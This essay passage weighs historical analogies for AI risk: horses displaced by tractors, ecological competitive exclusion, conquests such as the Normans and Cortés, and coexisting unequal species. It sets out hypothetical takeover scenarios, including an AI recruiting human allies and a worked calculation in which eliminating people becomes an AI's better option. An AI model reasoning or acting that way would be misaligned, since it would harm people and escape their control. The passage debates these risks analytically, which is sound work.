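Leontief saw the main weakness of his comparison. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support family incomes without slowing automation. Horses also owned nothing, so a farmer who replaced one with a tractor kept all the gains. A person who loses a job to an AI system may own shares in the company that built it.

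These differences protect people only as long as votes and property give them power. Votes would give them less power if governments no longer needed people, as Kulveit and his colleagues fear. Horses never had these protections, so their fate offers little evidence of how long people's protections would last.

People can also change jobs more easily than horses. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by 1960 the tractor was saving American farms the work of about 1.7 million people. Those people could work in factories, shops and offices, where a horse was no use. People would lose this advantage if AI could do the new jobs too, and economists disagree mainly about whether it could.

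Leontief's warning has not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. Tim H observes that most economists now dismiss the horse comparison, partly because of this failure. He thinks the comparison still disproves the claim that machines can never cause permanent mass unemployment. He is right, since one counterexample is enough, but we cannot infer from it how likely such unemployment is.

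The engine did not lead to a massacre either. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection after buying a tractor. By 1999 the number of horses in the United States had recovered to 5.3 million, a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, and nearly all of them were for recreation. This recovery gives some support to Christiano's hope that a slight preference for people would save them, although the number of horses depends on what their owners enjoy.

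### Species that lost their place

The comparison with extinct species often relies on a principle from ecology. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put it in four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." More exactly, a population A will completely displace a population B, and B will become extinct, if

1. the two do not interbreed and occupy exactly the same ecological niche, meaning that they live in the same way on the same resources;
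2. they live in the same territory; and
3. A multiplies even slightly faster than B.

Hardin illustrates the third condition with an odd bank that has two depositors. It pays one of them 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each has. The withdrawals leave the ratio between the accounts unchanged, so after t years it is

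ratio = starting ratio × (1.0201 / 1.02)^t

If the two depositors start with equal amounts, the luckier one has ten times as much as the other after about 23,500 years, and eventually has almost all the money. A larger difference in growth rates widens the gap much faster. If the number of AI copies doubled every year while the human population grew by 1 per cent, the ratio of copies to people would rise more than 900-fold in ten years.

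A later rule, from the ecologist David Tilman, predicts that when several species need the same scarce resource, the species that can survive on the least of it will win. AI copies have the same advantage over human workers if they cost less to keep. Tilman's rule also allows two species to coexist if different resources limit them, such as nitrogen for one and phosphorus for the other. People and AI systems might coexist if food limited people and computer chips limited AI systems, but both would still need land and energy.

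The evidence for exclusion is less clear-cut than the principle. The biologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but which one survived could vary even when he kept conditions as constant as he could. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that many species of plankton live together in the same water and compete for the same scarce nutrients. He noted that the principle assumes an equilibrium, which a lake may never reach. Devereaux made a similar objection to Malthus.

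Hardin did not think such cases could refute the principle. If two species coexist, an ecologist who believes in the principle looks for an overlooked difference between their niches. Hardin argued that scientists test a whole model rather than one law at a time, and that Newton's first law cannot be refuted on its own either. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* a few months later, found little justification for the principle as ecologists usually stated it and warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect evidence. The principle therefore cannot be used to determine whether people and machines would be complete competitors, only what would follow if they were.

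Most species that people have wiped out were not complete competitors of humans. A farmer who clears a rainforest does not live like the frogs and orchids in it, but still destroys their home. The risk argument depends only on this looser kind of conflict, in which one side wants the land for something else. Human history has many examples, and in most of them people bore the victims no ill will.

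However, no displaced species designed its competitor. If ants could have shaped the human brain so that hurting an ant felt like touching a hot stove, they would have little to fear from us. AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals. That is a large advantage over the frogs, but its value depends on how well the developers' methods work, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that they sometimes fail.

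People can also see exclusion coming and prevent it. In Hardin's examples from economics, firms avoid direct competition by selling slightly different products, workers form unions, and governments break up monopolies before one competitor takes the whole market. Unlike other animals, people could pass laws to limit how much land and power AI systems use, provided they acted while they still controlled both.

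### Conquest

Unlike the other two cases, conquest answers the objection that people start with nearly all the land, factories and weapons. Some people who warn about AI cite the Normans. In 1066 a few thousand Norman and allied soldiers defeated the army of a much larger kingdom at Hastings, combining armoured cavalry with infantry. They then built castles and took over landholding, the law and the senior posts in the Church. Power now ran through their own networks, and the old English elite never regained it.

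Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro both began with small forces. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of their discontented subjects. Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the Inca emperor and took advantage of a civil war. An AI could also look for human allies, and the history of conquest suggests that it might find some. This part of the comparison applies best to AI because it does not depend on horses or gunpowder.

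Part of the Spaniards' advantage was luck, since disease had already weakened the Incas. The Normans were lucky too. Less than three weeks before Hastings, the English king had fought another formidable invader, Harald Hardrada of Norway, who died in the battle, and he then had to hurry south to meet the Normans. A list of famous conquests leaves out Hardrada and the other invaders who lost, so it shows that a small force can win but not how often.

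Conquerors were human, so they needed food, and they usually wanted people to grow it for them. Norman lords had no use for an estate without peasants. They also married into English families, and their descendants came to think of themselves as English. An AI that could run its own farms and factories would not need human workers, and it would not intermarry with humans.

Where conquerors wanted land more than labour, the conquered fared much worse. British settlers in Australia took the land of small, scattered Aboriginal communities, whose populations collapsed. If AI made human labour nearly worthless, Australia would be a better precedent than Norman England. But some people in Britain and Australia objected to the settlers' conduct, and such moral objections have at times restrained conquerors, though nobody knows whether an AI would have similar objections.

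### Unequal parties that live together

Critics of the risk argument can point to many cases in which a stronger party left a weaker one alone. These cases fall roughly under mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference. People could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain protection from other predators. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimming away takes less effort than killing all the jellyfish. Most people leave plankton alone because they never think about it.

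Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows that decide to raise an owl as their servant, and he hints that it ends badly. Critics reply that people and AI might relate more like bees and people. They argue that catastrophe is only a small part of what happens between species, and that we have no reason to expect AI to be different. In their view, an AI clever enough to destroy people easily would also be clever enough to avoid them or work with them easily.

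This last step fails if people have something the AI wants. Suppose eliminating people would take an AI 30 units of effort, avoiding them would take 5, and their resources are worth 10 units to it. Elimination leaves it 20 units worse off and avoidance only 5, so it avoids them. If it becomes ten times as capable and each option takes a tenth of the effort, elimination takes 3 units and gains 10, a net gain of 7, while avoidance still loses half a unit. Elimination is now the better option for the AI. If people's resources were worth nothing to it, it would keep avoiding them however capable it became.

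Some of these peaceful relations do not depend on the weaker side being able to hurt the stronger. Rival criminal gangs often divide territory because each fears retaliation, and jellyfish benefit from their sting. But people protect bees, which also sting, because they are useful and hard to replace. Plankton cannot threaten swimmers or bargain with them, and are safe only because swimmers want nothing from them.

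People might therefore be safe from a powerful AI they could not hurt, provided they were useful to it or it wanted nothing they need. But machines that could do every human job would make people much less useful, and an AI that kept building data centres and solar panels would eventually want land. The critics concede that indifference can be destructive, as it has been in the rainforest.

Humans may remain useful to advanced AI for longer than it seems. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Grace argues that people ignore ants because we can't communicate with them, not because ants have nothing to offer, as is commonly thought. Ants could do useful jobs in places too small for us. If we could offer the ants in a kitchen honey in the garden in return for leaving, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so they don't face this obstacle to trade.

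The kitchen example depends partly on the ants being a nuisance, since the householder offers them honey to avoid the bother of getting rid of them another way. If a perfect ant repellent cost less than the honey, the householder would have no reason to make the deal. The jobs in small spaces are a better example, because people would still have a reason to trade with ants for that work even if they had the repellent, though not if they had a cheap robot of the same size. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for the period in which AI systems still need people for some of their work.

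### Choosing a reference class

As with past forecasts, the share of cases that end badly depends on which cases one counts. Critics who include species with little contact, such as plankton, get a lower share than people who list only conquests. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of species, 990 pairs barely interact. In the other ten, the stronger species wants the weaker one's territory, and in eight of those the weaker one dies out. The extinction rate is then 0.8 per cent of all pairs, but 80 per cent of the pairs in conflict.

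A set of cases is more relevant if its members share whatever caused the outcome, and if nobody chose them for their outcomes. Whether the cases described here meet these two conditions seems to matter a great deal.

| Weaker party | Did the stronger side want its land or food? | Did the stronger side need its work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American farm horses after 1918 | Yes | Less every year | Numbers fell by almost 90 per cent by 1960 |
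| English peasants after 1066 | Yes | Yes | They lived on under new lords |
| Aboriginal Australians | Yes | Much less than their land | They lost their land, and many died |
| Bees | Sometimes | Yes | People keep and protect them |
| Jellyfish | No | No | People mostly leave them alone |

The worst outcomes came where the stronger side wanted the weaker side's resources and did not need its labor. This pattern makes sense and suggests which facts about AI would be worth knowing, though five hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule.

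Failed famine forecasts answer a different question. They warn that a predicted danger may never arrive. Horses and conquered peoples show what can happen once a stronger competitor is there. Both kinds of evidence fit into one estimate:

chance of loss = (chance that such a competitor appears) × (chance of loss if it does)

Someone who puts the first probability at 20 per cent and the second at 60 per cent gets a combined probability of 12 per cent. A sceptic who cites Ehrlich is arguing that the first is lower, and a writer who cites the horse is arguing that the second is higher, so they can both have a point.

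AI may also be too different from earlier cases for any of them to be a useful precedent. Leontief made a similar argument about computers in 1982, writing that past experience could no longer serve as a reliable guide because machines were taking over the work of the nervous system as well as the muscles (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). More than forty years later, most people who want a job still have one. The claim that a new technology is unlike all earlier ones is easy to make and does not by itself tell us what the technology will do.

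If AI really is without precedent, neither the absence of a past catastrophe nor the decline of the horse gives a base rate for how likely a catastrophe is. That does not make the chance zero or one half. Sceptics and those who fear a catastrophe would both have to argue from what AI systems can do, what goals they have, and who controls the things they need.

A farmer in 1915 could have learned more about the horse's future by listing the jobs that only a horse could do than by counting how often people had wrongly predicted its end. According to Olmstead and Rhode, early tractors could plough but were no use for weeding between rows of growing crops, so farms still needed horses. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both, and within sixteen years general-purpose tractors of this type made up 85 per cent of sales.
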